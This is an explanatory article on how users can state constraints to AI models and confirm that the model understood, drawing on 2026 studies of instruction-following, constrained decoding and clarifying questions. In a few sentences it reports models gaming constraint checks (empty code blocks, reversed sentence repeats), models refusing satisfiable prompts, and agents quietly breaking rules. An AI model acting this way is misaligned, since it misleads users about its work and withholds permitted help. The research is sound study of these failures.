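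Adding a clause that stated the prerequisite, such as the couch being too heavy to carry, helped the models that tended to miss constraints. Compared with an irrelevant clause of the same length, it raised Llama 4 Scout's rate of correct choices by 16 percentage points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12. It raised the stronger models' rates by at most 7. General advice helped much less. Li and colleagues tested three general prompts on four models, including one that told the model to list the conditions necessary for the goal. Selectivity clearly improved in only one of the twelve combinations, by about 4 points. A user who expects a model to miss a constraint should therefore state the specific fact behind it.

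The human scores are somewhat inflated, because the same people's answers were used to select the test scenarios. The models also had to choose between two options, whereas in an open conversation they could have asked where the car was. The results are therefore better evidence of how models fail on such questions than of how often they fail in practice.

### What developers intend and what users expect

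Developers do want their models to fill in what users leave out. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026 to set out how its Claude models should behave, rejects "naive instruction-following" as an account of helpfulness. It lists five things for Claude to attend to, including the user's autonomy and wellbeing. Three of the five bear directly on how to read a request:

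- Immediate desires are the specific outcomes the user wants from the exchange.
- Final goals are the deeper aims behind the request.
- Background desiderata are standards that the response should meet although the user didn't state them, and might not mention even if asked about their goals.

Someone who asks for help with a bug, for example, wants that bug gone. Their final goal is presumably a program that works, so they would like to hear about a second bug. They also expect the fix to be in the same programming language. Anthropic would count the language among the background desiderata, its constitution's term for whatever the user takes for granted, whether or not they could do without it. If the user can't run any other language, it is also a constraint in the sense used here.

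The document is evidence of what Anthropic is aiming for, but Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. Claude can fall short by inferring too much, as Claude Opus 4.6's results on CORE-100 show.

Users seem to expect an AI to infer much less than a human colleague would. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to describe a project lasting several months. Each spent 20 minutes writing a version for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI, then explained the differences in an interview. The versions for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the colleague.

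People also told colleagues the goal and why it mattered and left the route open, whereas all 16 prescribed the AI's outputs in detail. One asked for a novelty score between 0 and 100, and another for a five-act story structure. Many also listed the sources to use or the points at which the AI had to stop and report. One participant explicitly gave the AI permission to explore, which nobody thought a colleague needed.

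Interviewees said they expected an AI to follow an instruction literally and miss its purpose. One software engineer worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a powerful one that was very hard to maintain. He trusted a colleague to work out that the project needed something simple.

Nobody ran the specifications, so the study shows what people believe about AI, not whether they are right. The participants all worked at the researchers' institution and had long experience with AI tools, though with models that are now old. Their caution is understandable given how unstable the guesses were in Yang and colleagues' experiments. But some of the extra detail was probably unnecessary, and an AI that has to follow all of it may do worse on the parts that matter. The participants also didn't want to write this way forever, and hoped for an AI that would question an unclear request before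 starting work.

### A rule for what to state

A user should state requirements that are important and that the AI is unlikely to guess. A working "delete" button is essential to most TODO apps, but the user can leave it unstated because nearly any model will include one. The exact shade of the button is hard to guess, but it can usually go unstated too, since most users would accept a different one.

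The rule can be put in symbols. Let p be the chance that the AI meets a condition if the user leaves it out, and q the chance if they state it. Let c be the cost of a miss and k the cost of stating the condition, which includes the user's time and any harm to the other items on the list. The user should state it if

(q − p) × c > k.

Suppose a model preserves the task list after the browser closes in 60% of attempts if the user doesn't ask for this, and in 98% if the user does. If each failure takes the user an hour to fix, stating the condition takes a few seconds and saves an average of 0.38 × 60, or about 23 minutes. If the model puts a heading on the page 97% of the time whether or not the user asks, asking for one saves no time. Users will rarely know the real numbers, but rough guesses are often enough.

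Facts about the user's own situation belong in the request because a model has almost no chance of inferring them, for example that the colleague who will maintain the app reads only JavaScript. Conditions for special cases belong there too, since models guessed few of them. Ordinary formatting requirements can usually be left out. Whether to state conditions that follow from the goal is harder to decide. A person who reads the advice will notice that the car is still at home, but an agent acting on its own may not, so these conditions are worth stating briefly for an agent.

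How much a missed requirement matters depends on whether the user would notice it. If the app looks cramped on a phone, they will see it within a minute and can ask for a change. If the AI copied code in breach of a licence, they may never find out, or may find out only when someone takes legal action. Most requests should therefore include means constraints. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested rarely followed rules that their instructions left out, and the violations weren't visible in the finished work.

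The current value of p is not enough for a prompt that will run many times, because an update can change it. A developer can state every condition whose violation would cause serious problems, or leave some out and test for them after each update. Yang and colleagues recommend regularly checking all the conditions, including those the prompt omits.

The rule can't help with a condition the user hasn't thought of. The AI may ask about it, or the user may recognise it once they see a draft. Stating the purpose might also help, because it gives the AI something to infer from. For example, "I want to learn programming from this" suggests comments, simple code and no clever tricks. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested whether this works, but it takes only a sentence to try.

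## How to state constraints, and what each one costs

The conditions "make it short" and "use at most 120 words" may express the same wish, but a program can check only the second. Each condition also makes the request harder to satisfy. A model that has to meet many at once often misses one, and it may do the task itself less well.

In "We Need Structured Output" (2024), Liu and colleagues surveyed 51 industry professionals about when they want to constrain a language model's output. They collected 134 use cases and divided the constraints into two levels. Low-level constraints concern structure and length, such as requiring valid JSON, a text format that other programs can read. High-level constraints concern meaning and style, such as not making things up. Respondents mostly preferred menus and buttons for low-level constraints and ordinary language for high-level ones. A program can check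 most low-level constraints but few high-level ones.

### Turning a wish into a test

A verifiable constraint is one a program can check without judgement. To turn a wish into one, it helps to imagine a draft that fails and identify what is wrong with it. Someone who wants code that a beginner can read might object to missing comments, page-long functions and variable names like "x2". Each objection suggests a rule, such as "no function longer than 20 lines".

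If no rule expresses what the user wants, the user can put a yes-or-no question to a judge model, an AI model that decides whether an output meets a condition. "Could someone in their first month of programming explain what each function does?" is a better question than "Is this readable?", which leaves the reader unspecified.

| Wish | Test for a program | Question for a judge model | What the program would miss |
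|---|---|---|---|
| Code that a beginner can read | A comment above every function | Could someone in their first month of programming explain each function? | Comments that only repeat the function's name |
| A short reply | At most 120 words | Does every sentence help to answer the question? | A short reply that leaves out the answer |
| A muted palette | Average colour saturation below 40% | Would most people call these colours muted? | One neon boat on a grey sea |

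Models sometimes meet a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models prompts with up to 12 constraints each and checked the answers with programs. One constraint required code blocks, and in 82.4% of the answers that passed, the blocks were empty. Another required sentence lengths that read the same forwards and backwards, and some models met it by writing a few sentences and repeating them in reverse order.

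Programs that check constraints also reject good answers. In an earlier version of Vasileva's test, models wrote an essay without the letter "j" and then added a note saying they had avoided "j", which put the letter in their response. An audit of 55,962 recorded failures found 5,733 doubtful ones, almost two thirds of which came from such notes.

A sharp limit turns a matter of degree into pass or fail. A 48-word answer fails a test for exactly 50 words, although hardly any reader would mind the difference. If 45 to 55 words would do, the user should say so.

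Judge models avoid some of these problems but introduce others. For *SEQUOR*, a test of long conversations, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) took constraints from real chats and kept only those on which three judge models agreed in at least 70% of cases, to filter out constraints like "Write a creative response". The judge they chose recognised 98.8% of the answers that broke a constraint, but only 88.3% of those that met it. If its errors are independent, using it to check three constraints would reject an answer that met all three 31% of the time. The true figure may be lower, because the test answers came from other models told to meet or break the constraints, and the researchers checked only some of them by hand.

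Different judges also apply different standards. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three judge models score the same answers from 14 models. The choice of judge changed a model's score by 7.1 points on average but left the ranking almost unchanged. A judge is therefore more reliable for comparing two versions of a prompt over many outputs than for assessing a single output.

### How constrained decoding enforces a format

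Sometimes a system can make a violation impossible, so that nobody has to check for it. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Constrained decoding steps in before each choice:

1. The user or developer supplies an exact description of the permitted outputs, such as a list of labels or the fields of a JSON file.
2. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
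3. A separate program works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output and sets the probability of all the others to zero.
4. The program scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and the system picks a token from them.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the output is complete.

Suppose a TODO app must label each task's priority "low", "medium" or "high". The model gives "Probably" a probability of 0.50, "medium" 0.30, "high" 0.10, "low" 0.05 and everything else 0.05. The program removes everything except the three labels, so the app always gets one it can read. The remaining probabilities total 0.45, and dividing each by 0.45 gives "medium" 0.67, "high" 0.22 and "low" 0.11.

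The label may still be wrong. Constrained decoding can enforce a constraint only if a program can tell, partway through the output, which next tokens still allow the finished output to meet it. No program can do this for "friendly", "true" or "code that works". A 120-word limit is a borderline case, because the program can stop the model from writing a 121st word but can't make it plan a reply that ends sensibly by then. Constrained decoding also can't enforce means constraints, such as "don't copy code from the web", because they concern how the output is produced. The method doesn't work for image generators that refine the whole picture at once, since they have no sequence of tokens to restrict.

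Excluding tokens one at a time can even favour an answer to which the model gives a low probability. Suppose a weather app permits only the labels "light snow" and "wet". On a day of light rain, the model starts with "light" with probability 0.9 and "wet" with probability 0.1. After "light", it writes "rain" 99% of the time and "snow" 1% of the time. Without restrictions, it would therefore write "wet" 10% of the time and "light snow" 0.9% of the time. But the app allows "light", since it could lead to "light snow", and excludes "rain" only at the next step. The model can then only continue with "snow", so the app reports light snow on 90% of such days.

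The developer could add "light rain" to the list, or let the model answer freely and then convert the answer into a label. Forcing the format is safest when the permitted outputs include the answers the model would be likely to give without the constraint.

### How constraints multiply

Most requests contain several constraints, and the output has to meet all of them. If a model meets each constraint with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it meets every constraint in a list of ten with probability 0.95^10, or 0.60, and in a list of twenty with probability 0.36. To meet all ten 90% of the time, it would need a probability of about 0.99 for each. Joint success, which also requires passing the outcome test, is rarer still.

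The output must still meet a constraint that the user leaves out of the prompt, so leaving it out improves the odds of meeting every constraint only if stating it would make the others harder to meet. Suppose a user has stated eight constraints, each with a 0.95 chance of being met, and is considering stating a ninth that would lower the chance for each of the other eight to 0.94.

| | Model meets the ninth if unstated | Model meets it if stated | All nine met if unstated | All nine met if stated |
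|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual condition | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Near-default condition | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Stating the ninth condition pays off only if it is the unusual one, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that stating everything can backfire.

The simple calculation with 0.95 assumes that constraints fail independently and that adding more doesn't make the others harder to meet. Vasileva's experiment tests both assumptions. Each prompt asked for a short text and set 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types.

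Adding constraints did make the others harder. Averaged over the 15 models, the chance of meeting any one constraint in a prompt with k constraints was about

72% × 0.922^(k − 1).

This gives 72% for a constraint on its own and 41% for each constraint when there are eight. These figures are averages, and results vary widely between models and between constraints.

The assumption that constraints fail independently held up better. Vasileva measured how often two constraints failed together, on a scale where 0 means their failures are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. The average over 601 pairs was 0.067. In most of the exceptions, both constraints depended on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences usually also fails to spell a given word with the first letters of its sentences, and this pair scored 0.50.

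Even so, multiplying the average pass rates underestimates how often models meet every constraint. With eight constraints and an average pass rate of 0.41, the product is less than 0.1%, but the models met all eight 5.7% of the time. One reason is that the average pools strong and weak models. If one model meets each constraint with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the average is 0.5, and 0.5^8 is 0.4%. But the stronger model meets all eight 43% of the time, so the two models average about 22%.

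Some failures also occur together. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, and a refusal misses most of the constraints at once. Vasileva took the median correlation across models, which could hide joint failures that only a few models produce. Multiplying pass rates is therefore a reasonable guide for one model whose rates are known, as long as the rates come from prompts of about the same length.

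In Vasileva's test, the strongest model, GPT-5.5, had less than a 50% chance of meeting every constraint when a prompt contained seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% with three or fewer. Newer models would presumably do better. The limit on output length also lowered some models' results. Raising it from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved Claude Opus 4.7 from tenth place to second.

### Which constraints are expensive

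The kind of constraint matters a great deal. These are some of Vasileva's pass rates, averaged over the 15 models:

| Constraint | Alone in the prompt | Across prompts with 1 to 12 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Include a bullet list | 99% | 67% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
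| Keep every word within a range of lengths | 82% | 47% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |

Almost every model can write three paragraphs when that is the only condition. The pass rate drops when the model also has to keep track of other things. It drops less for including or avoiding a word, probably because the model can meet that constraint with one choice, whereas a count or a length limit applies to the whole text. Exact word counts are especially hard, and the models met them at most 15% of the time.

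Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts that no answer could satisfy, such as one forbidding the letter "e" and requiring the word "telephone". When a required word contained a forbidden letter, the models included the word at least 73% of the time and avoided the letter at most 7% of the time. When one constraint banned digits and another required numbers, they usually obeyed the ban. The models still favored the required word over the letter ban when Vasileva added two to six other constraints.

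When a prompt contained too many demands to meet together, the models kept the easy ones and dropped the exact counts. The choice didn't depend on what the user cared about in either situation, since the prompts didn't include that information. Some of the finer comparisons rest on only three prompts, but when a request contains a contradiction, the model won't necessarily give up the less important half.

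Xu and colleagues tested how well 14 models meet constraints in conversations of 4 to 10 user messages. Programs checked each final answer against one to three constraints. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met all of them in 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%. On tasks with a single constraint, the average was 33.4%. It was 20.5% when there were two and 12.5% when there were three, a relative drop of about 39% each time.

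In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the pass rate for individual constraints stayed between 33.4% and 40.1% as the number of constraints grew, whereas in Vasileva's experiment individual constraints became harder to meet. Xu and colleagues used at most three program-checked constraints and kept only tasks for which a strong model had produced at least one fully correct answer in eight attempts. This filter removes combinations that fit together badly, so it may have hidden some of the effect Vasileva found.

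In a separate set of tasks, judge models checked conditions such as a persona or an intended audience. The tested models met 90.6% of individual conditions, and this share stayed between 84% and 93% however many conditions a task had. But tasks had an average of 6.8 conditions, and no model met all of them in more than 76.5% of tasks. So conditions that people find natural seem much easier for models than exact rules about form, but having many of them is still a problem.

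Xu and colleagues took the program-checked constraints from IFBench, a collection of 58 deliberately unusual constraint types that Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. Many models at the time scored above 80% on an older, widely used set of 25 types, but leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on the new ones. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to the old set, meaning that they had learned those particular constraints without learning to follow constraints in general. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap, but Pyatkin and colleagues also chose the new constraints to be challenging, so unfamiliarity can't explain all of it.

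Training one 8-billion-parameter model with rewards for meeting constraints raised its score on IFBench from 28.9% to 45.9%. But models trained this way tended to put the constraint ahead of the task. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, such a model may avoid repetition at the expense of the recipe. A related model's score on a general test of chat quality fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after similar training.

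### Constraints in a long conversation

Models can also become less likely to follow a constraint as a conversation gets longer. Xu and colleagues found no sign of this within ten messages, and models followed constraints from the first message as well as recent ones. Canaverde and colleagues tested 11 models in conversations of 50 user messages, where the topic could change from one message to the next. Even with a single constraint, such as writing every answer in a snarky tone, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first answer and the last.

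With three constraints from the start, accuracy fell by 38%. When users added the second and third later, it fell by 63%, but this figure compares one constraint at the beginning with three at the end, so part of the drop comes from having more constraints. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model, lost up to 12% with a single constraint and 40% when users added constraints one by one. Most of the other models were fairly small, and stronger ones may stay accurate for longer.

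Models with a small context window (the amount of text they can take in at once) may no longer have had access to the first message. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy still fell by 27% on average in a version of the test where every active constraint appeared within the last 15 messages.

When the user replaced an old constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to about its initial level and then declined again. Canaverde and colleagues didn't test whether repeating the same constraint also restores accuracy, but it seems likely, and repeating a sentence takes almost no effort.

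### What constraints cost the task itself

A model can meet every constraint and still get the task wrong. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, measured how often adding constraints causes this. They gave a model problems in mathematics, question answering and programming, and kept only those it solved. From each correct answer they derived five constraints that the answer already met, one each for method, length, style, keywords and structure. For example, if the model had solved a problem with two linear equations, a constraint might be to use two linear equations.

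The researchers then added the five constraints to the problem and asked the model again. The share of problems it still solved is its SustainScore. A correct answer that meets the constraints must exist, because the model has just written one. (In a manual check of 200 constraints, 195 did fit the original answer.)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, 91.4%, with 96.7% in mathematics, 85.0% in question answering and 92.6% in programming. GPT-4.1 mini scored 94.3% in mathematics but only 50.8% in programming.

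These losses aren't all due to the constraints. Some of the original successes were lucky, and any change to the wording will lose a few of them. The same change might also turn some of the original failures into successes, but SustainScore doesn't count those. The right baseline is therefore the number of successes a model loses when the prompt changes without any new constraints. Qi and colleagues measured this for six models by paraphrasing each mathematics problem to the length of the version with constraints.

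| | Still solved after paraphrasing | Still solved with five constraints | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.7% | 86.5% | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 87.2% | 5.4 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron 14B | 95.7% | 91.1% | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 93.2% | 90.3% | 2.9 |
| GLM-Z1 32B | 97.9% | 89.9% | 8.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.5% | 91.3% | 4.2 |

The loss from paraphrasing averages 5.4 points, about half of the total loss, although Qi and colleagues call it negligible. The constraints themselves lowered these models' scores by roughly 3 to 8 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3.3% of its successes in mathematics, so the constraints may not have hurt its performance there.

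The paraphrase test didn't include programming, so nobody knows how much of GPT-4.1 mini's loss in programming came from constraints. But the model lost half of its successes, far more than any model lost through paraphrasing, so constraints probably account for much of the loss. Some of the failed answers may still have solved the core problem. When Qi and colleagues read 50 failures from all three fields, one of the two main types was an answer with the right core solution but the wrong format or a missing part.

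They also tried one constraint at a time on the smaller models. In programming, the models kept 70.0% of their successes under a keyword constraint, 73.9% under a length constraint and 87.4% under a structure constraint. The keyword result makes sense, since banning a word can rule out a command that the program needs. In mathematics, the kind of constraint made little difference.

When models had to include keywords in their answers to mathematics problems, the success rate fell mostly over the first five keywords and then levelled off. The models included the keywords more than 94% of the time on average but solved only 84% of the problems. A user who checked only for the keywords would have missed the wrong answers.

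A second experiment for programming used different additions. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) gave five older OpenAI models 164 programming problems. They tested all 27 combinations of data format (none, JSON or XML), persona (none, a developer or a senior developer) and urgency (none, moderate or extreme). Only the format constrains the output, because "You are a senior developer" and "this is an emergency" don't rule out any program.

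The paper's headline result is a loss of 12.2 points for GPT-4o mini when the prompt combined JSON, the senior developer and moderate urgency. The loss is relative to a predicted score of 85.4%, which comes from adding the separate effects of all three to the plain prompt's score. The model solved 73.8% of the problems with the plain prompt and 79.3% with JSON alone. With all three additions it solved 73.2%, which is one problem fewer than with the plain prompt.

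There was little reason to expect the effects to add up, because if JSON and urgency help with the same ten problems, using both can't help with twenty. The low scores for plain prompts also look suspicious. The reasoning model o3-mini solved only 59.8% of the problems with the plain prompt and about 88% with a required format. Jadhav and colleagues attribute this to its hidden reasoning, but perhaps their software was worse at finding the code in a free-form answer.

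The results for GPT-4.1 mini are more informative, because Qi and colleagues also tested this model. Jadhav and colleagues' 27 prompts gave scores between 83.5% and 90.2%, with 87.2% for the plain prompt. So even the worst combination scored less than 4 points below the plain prompt, while five constraints on method, length, style, keywords and structure halved the same model's successes. The two sets of problems overlap but aren't identical. Still, the contrast suggests that asking for code in a particular wrapper usually lowers scores only slightly, and much less than restricting the code itself. Better software for extracting the code from the answers may also explain some of the difference.

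### Practical advice

Letting a program handle a constraint is better than asking the model more firmly. If ten independent constraints each have a 0.95 chance of being met, moving four of them to a program that never fails raises the chance of meeting all ten from 0.60 to 0.74. Constrained decoding can enforce JSON and fixed labels. Ordinary software can sort a list, change capitalization or put a finished answer into a template. Vasileva found no way of choosing or arranging constraints that avoided the decline, and concluded that only better pass rates for individual constraints would help.

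Users should word constraints as loosely as they can accept. "Between 100 and 150 words" is easier to meet than "exactly 120 words", and "use short paragraphs" may be enough for someone who was about to ask for exactly four. Users should be especially wary of length limits and banned words when asking for code. A user who wants a brief explanation should say that the limit applies to the explanation and not to the program.

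You can usually leave out a persona. In Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, including one changed the average score of the four standard models by less than 2 points.

More reasoning is worth the extra tokens when a request has several exact constraints. Xu and colleagues found that turning on reasoning mode in Qwen3.5 27B raised the share of tasks with every constraint met from 22.3% to 37.6%, but used about eight times as many tokens. Telling a model to plan first uses fewer tokens than reasoning mode, but it didn't help in Vasileva's tests of three models. Asking a model to check and revise its own answer raised the success rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but didn't raise it for Claude Opus 4.7.

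Repeated attempts help less than one would expect. If a model succeeds with probability p and its attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^5, which is 83% when p is 0.3. In Vasileva's tests, five attempts gave only about two fifths of the improvement expected from independent attempts, because the model tended to fail on the same prompts each time. After two or three failures, the user should find out which constraint is causing them and relax it or fix that part by hand.

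In a long conversation, the user can repeat the constraints that still apply about every ten messages, or start a new conversation with all of them in the first message. Developers who run the same prompt many times should test the whole prompt on a sample of real inputs and count how often an output passes both the outcome test and every constraint test. They should then rerun the sample with one constraint removed at a time, still checking the outputs against the removed constraint. If the outputs still meet it, that constraint can be left out of the prompt.

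## How to confirm that the AI has understood

Even a carefully worded request can have two readings. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, it could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that appears more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A user who wanted the second version might get the first, which runs without errors and looks fine.

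### Before, during or after the work

Terry and colleagues distinguish three times when the user can confirm the AI's interpretation. The AI can explain it and wait for approval, explain it while working, or deliver the result with an account of what it did.

They recommend confirming before acting when actions are costly, affect safety or can't be undone. A booking agent should show the user the flight before paying for it. Acting first saves time when the AI has understood the request, or when fixing the result is no more work than fixing the description. A code editor can guess the next line, because ignoring a bad guess takes a second.

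Confirming during the work lets the AI ask questions that come up only once it has seen the material. For example, an agent can't ask which of two sales tables to use until it has opened the database and found both. The drawback is that the AI may have to redo work it has already done on a wrong assumption.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly a clarification loses its value. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 task variants and supplied it at a fixed point, from 10% to 90% of the way through the work. They based the length of the work on runs with full instructions. The table gives the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

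| Tasks and missing information | Full instructions | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools: the goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Repairing code: the goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Repairing code: a constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

In the tool tasks, which took only 6 to 20 actions, learning the goal halfway through was barely better than never learning it. In the code repairs, learning it helped even 90% of the way through, presumably because an agent can rewrite code. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the halfway point does worse than none.

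In the code repairs, information about constraints lost value with delay at about the same rate as information about the goal, so those results don't suggest that constraints can wait longer. The tool tasks don't show whether constraints can wait longer than the goal, because agents hardly ever succeeded at the tasks with a missing constraint, even with full instructions. The samples are also small, with 18 to 31 task-model pairs behind each row for the supplied information.

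### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a misreading wastes 30 minutes of the user's time and answering a question takes 2. If the chance of a misreading is 20%, asking saves an average of 0.20 × 30, or 6 minutes, which is well over the 2 minutes it takes to answer. If the chance is 5%, asking saves only 1.5 minutes and isn't worthwhile. The break-even point is 2/30, or about 7%.

This assumes that the question always exposes the misreading. More generally, let m be the chance of a misreading, d the chance that the question exposes it, L the cost of the misreading and a the cost of asking. Asking pays if

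m × d × L > a.

If the question exposes only half of all misreadings, the break-even point doubles to about 13%. The time lost to a misreading, L, matters even more. If a misreading would waste ten hours, a 2-minute question that always exposes it is worth asking whenever the chance of a misreading is above 1 in 300. If a misreading only produces a bad poster that the user can reject and replace within a minute, the question isn't worth asking even when a misreading is certain.

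The user can rarely quantify m, and neither can the AI, which also doesn't know L unless someone has told it. A user who knows that a mistake would have serious consequences should therefore say so, or write "ask me before you start".

### Clarifying questions

A question is useful only if the AI finds what the request leaves open, decides whether it matters, and uses the answer. Such a question can catch a mistaken outcome ("Do you want to use this app or learn from it?") or a missed constraint ("Does it have to work offline?"). *ClarEval* (2026) tests for both by removing the goal from some coding tasks and a constraint from others.

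The hard part is deciding when the AI should ask a clarifying question. The assistant in *Curiosity by Design* (2025) uses one model to judge whether a coding request is clear enough and another to write questions if it isn't. According to *CONTRA* (2026), models that decide for themselves when to ask often fail to ask necessary questions. ClarifyGPT instead writes several programs and asks about differences in their behavior, which leads to many unnecessary questions.

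Gulati and colleagues also watched three models that were free to ask questions, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. Newer models may behave differently.

The best evidence on how much asking questions helps comes from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which built 100 software tasks from real freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The coding agent got an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, a language model that knew the full requirements. The agent then wrote the software without further help, and passed a task only if the software passed every acceptance test.

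| | No questions | Questions before coding | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions helped both models a lot, but they stopped too early. Across the nine models in the study, agents had complete information on an average of only 34 to 54% of the hidden requirements when they ended the conversation. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of tasks.

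Ordinary users will probably gain less. The researchers chose tasks with important details missing, and some of those details were about how the tests would run the software. Without them, even a good program might fail. Unlike most real clients, the simulated client also had an answer to every question and a second agent to check its replies for mistakes.

Li, Wang and colleagues also let the two models in the table ask questions while coding, and their pass rates fell to 26% and 13%. The researchers suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. An agent that may ask at any time can still ask everything at the start, so the drop is more a weakness of these two models than a reason to refuse late questions. But until agents handle late questions better, it is better for users to answer questions before coding begins.

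### Restating the request

The AI can restate the request before it starts. In an example from Terry and colleagues, a user types "Write a TODO app" and the AI replies that it will write a basic one in JavaScript and HTML that lets the user add and delete items. A user who wanted a phone app for a team can then correct the AI.

Users can catch a mistaken outcome in a restatement more easily than a missed constraint, because the mistake is written down but they have to notice that the constraint is absent. Even experts can overlook such a gap. Lahiri describes a formal specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program to find the elements two lists have in common, which required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

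An automated check found this gap by changing the known right answer to an example and testing whether the specification still accepted it. Users can do something similar by asking what bad result the restatement would allow. It also helps to have the AI list the constraints separately and mark the ones it guessed. A restatement that only repeats the request is useless, since "I will remove the duplicates" fits both readings of the opening example.

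An AI that restates a requirement wrongly is much less likely to meet it, but even a correct restatement leaves a fair chance of failure. Li, Wang and colleagues asked each agent questions about 512 requirements after its conversation with the client. The agent wrote the software in a separate run that started from the same conversation but did not include the questions. Depending on the model, the software met a requirement 86 to 91% of the time when the agent had answered correctly about it, and 34 to 68% of the time when the agent had answered wrongly.

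GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, correctly explained that a program should report an error for malformed data and accept a valid empty list. But the code it then wrote began by converting the input to a list, which turned one kind of malformed data into a valid empty list.

The agents also misunderstood some requirements that the client had fully explained, answering questions about them wrongly in 3 to 6% of cases and incompletely in another 2 to 15%. It is therefore worth asking the AI to restate the whole job once after a long exchange of questions.

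### Working back from the code

A restatement describes what the AI intends to write, and the code may turn out differently. Translating the finished code back into ordinary language avoids this problem. Terry and colleagues describe a spreadsheet assistant, built by other researchers, that works as follows:

1. The user asks for a calculation in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes the code, which the user doesn't see.
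3. A conventional program translates the code into pseudocode, a series of steps in plain language.
4. The user edits any step that is wrong and resubmits the steps, and the model writes new code from them.

If a step reads "take the average of column D" and the user wanted the average of this year's orders, the user can see that the calculation includes every year. The method can catch a mistaken outcome or a missed constraint, as long as the mistake affects what the code does. It doesn't show whether the app looks cramped on a phone or whether the AI copied the code from somewhere. People who tried the assistant found the steps useful for understanding and debugging the code. But a program of several hundred lines would produce so many steps that most users would probably stop reading.

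*Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (Tian and Chen, 2026) describes Specine, a system that leaves AI agents to compare the request with the model's understanding of it. One agent writes the code and another writes tests from the request alone. If the code fails a test, a third agent describes the program's apparent purpose, inputs and outputs from the code alone. The system then compares this description with the original request, using ten rules about matters such as purpose, key terms and unusual inputs, and writes a clearer specification for the model's next attempt.

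Tian and Chen tested Specine with four models on five sets of competition problems. The models' rate of correct programs was on average 29.6% higher with Specine than with the best of ten other methods. On one set, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 65.3% of the problems with Specine and 55.7% with the best alternative. The models are old, and stronger ones presumably misread problems less often, so they would gain less from Specine.

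Specine can catch a mistaken outcome or a missed constraint if the request states it. Competition problems suit the method because they usually spell out everything that matters. With "remove the duplicates", the description of either program would match the request. Only the user could say which program was intended, and Specine never consults the user.

### Tests that expose a misreading

Lahiri uses "intent formalization" for turning an informal request into specifications that a computer can check. The simplest kind is a test consisting of an input and the right output. TiCoder, a system he helped develop, uses such tests to find out what the user means:

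1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
2. The system looks for tests on which the programs disagree.
3. It shows the user one of these tests, such as "1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should give 1, 3, 4", and the user answers yes, no or undefined.
4. It discards the programs that contradict the answer and repeats the process with those that are left.

This takes less effort than reading code, and the approved tests remain useful for checking later versions. In one study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written programs with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it, and reported less mental effort when using it. The study was small and used short, self-contained problems. Lahiri says that writing enough candidate programs becomes expensive when the code is long.

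Tests can expose a mistaken outcome or a missed constraint if it affects the program's output. They can't check whether the code is readable or follows constraints on how it produces that output. A more basic weakness is that TiCoder looks for tests on which the candidate programs disagree. If the model misreads the request in the same way every time, the candidates agree and the user never sees the test that would have exposed the mistake. For anything important, users should add their own example, preferably a tricky one.

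### Alternatives to choose from

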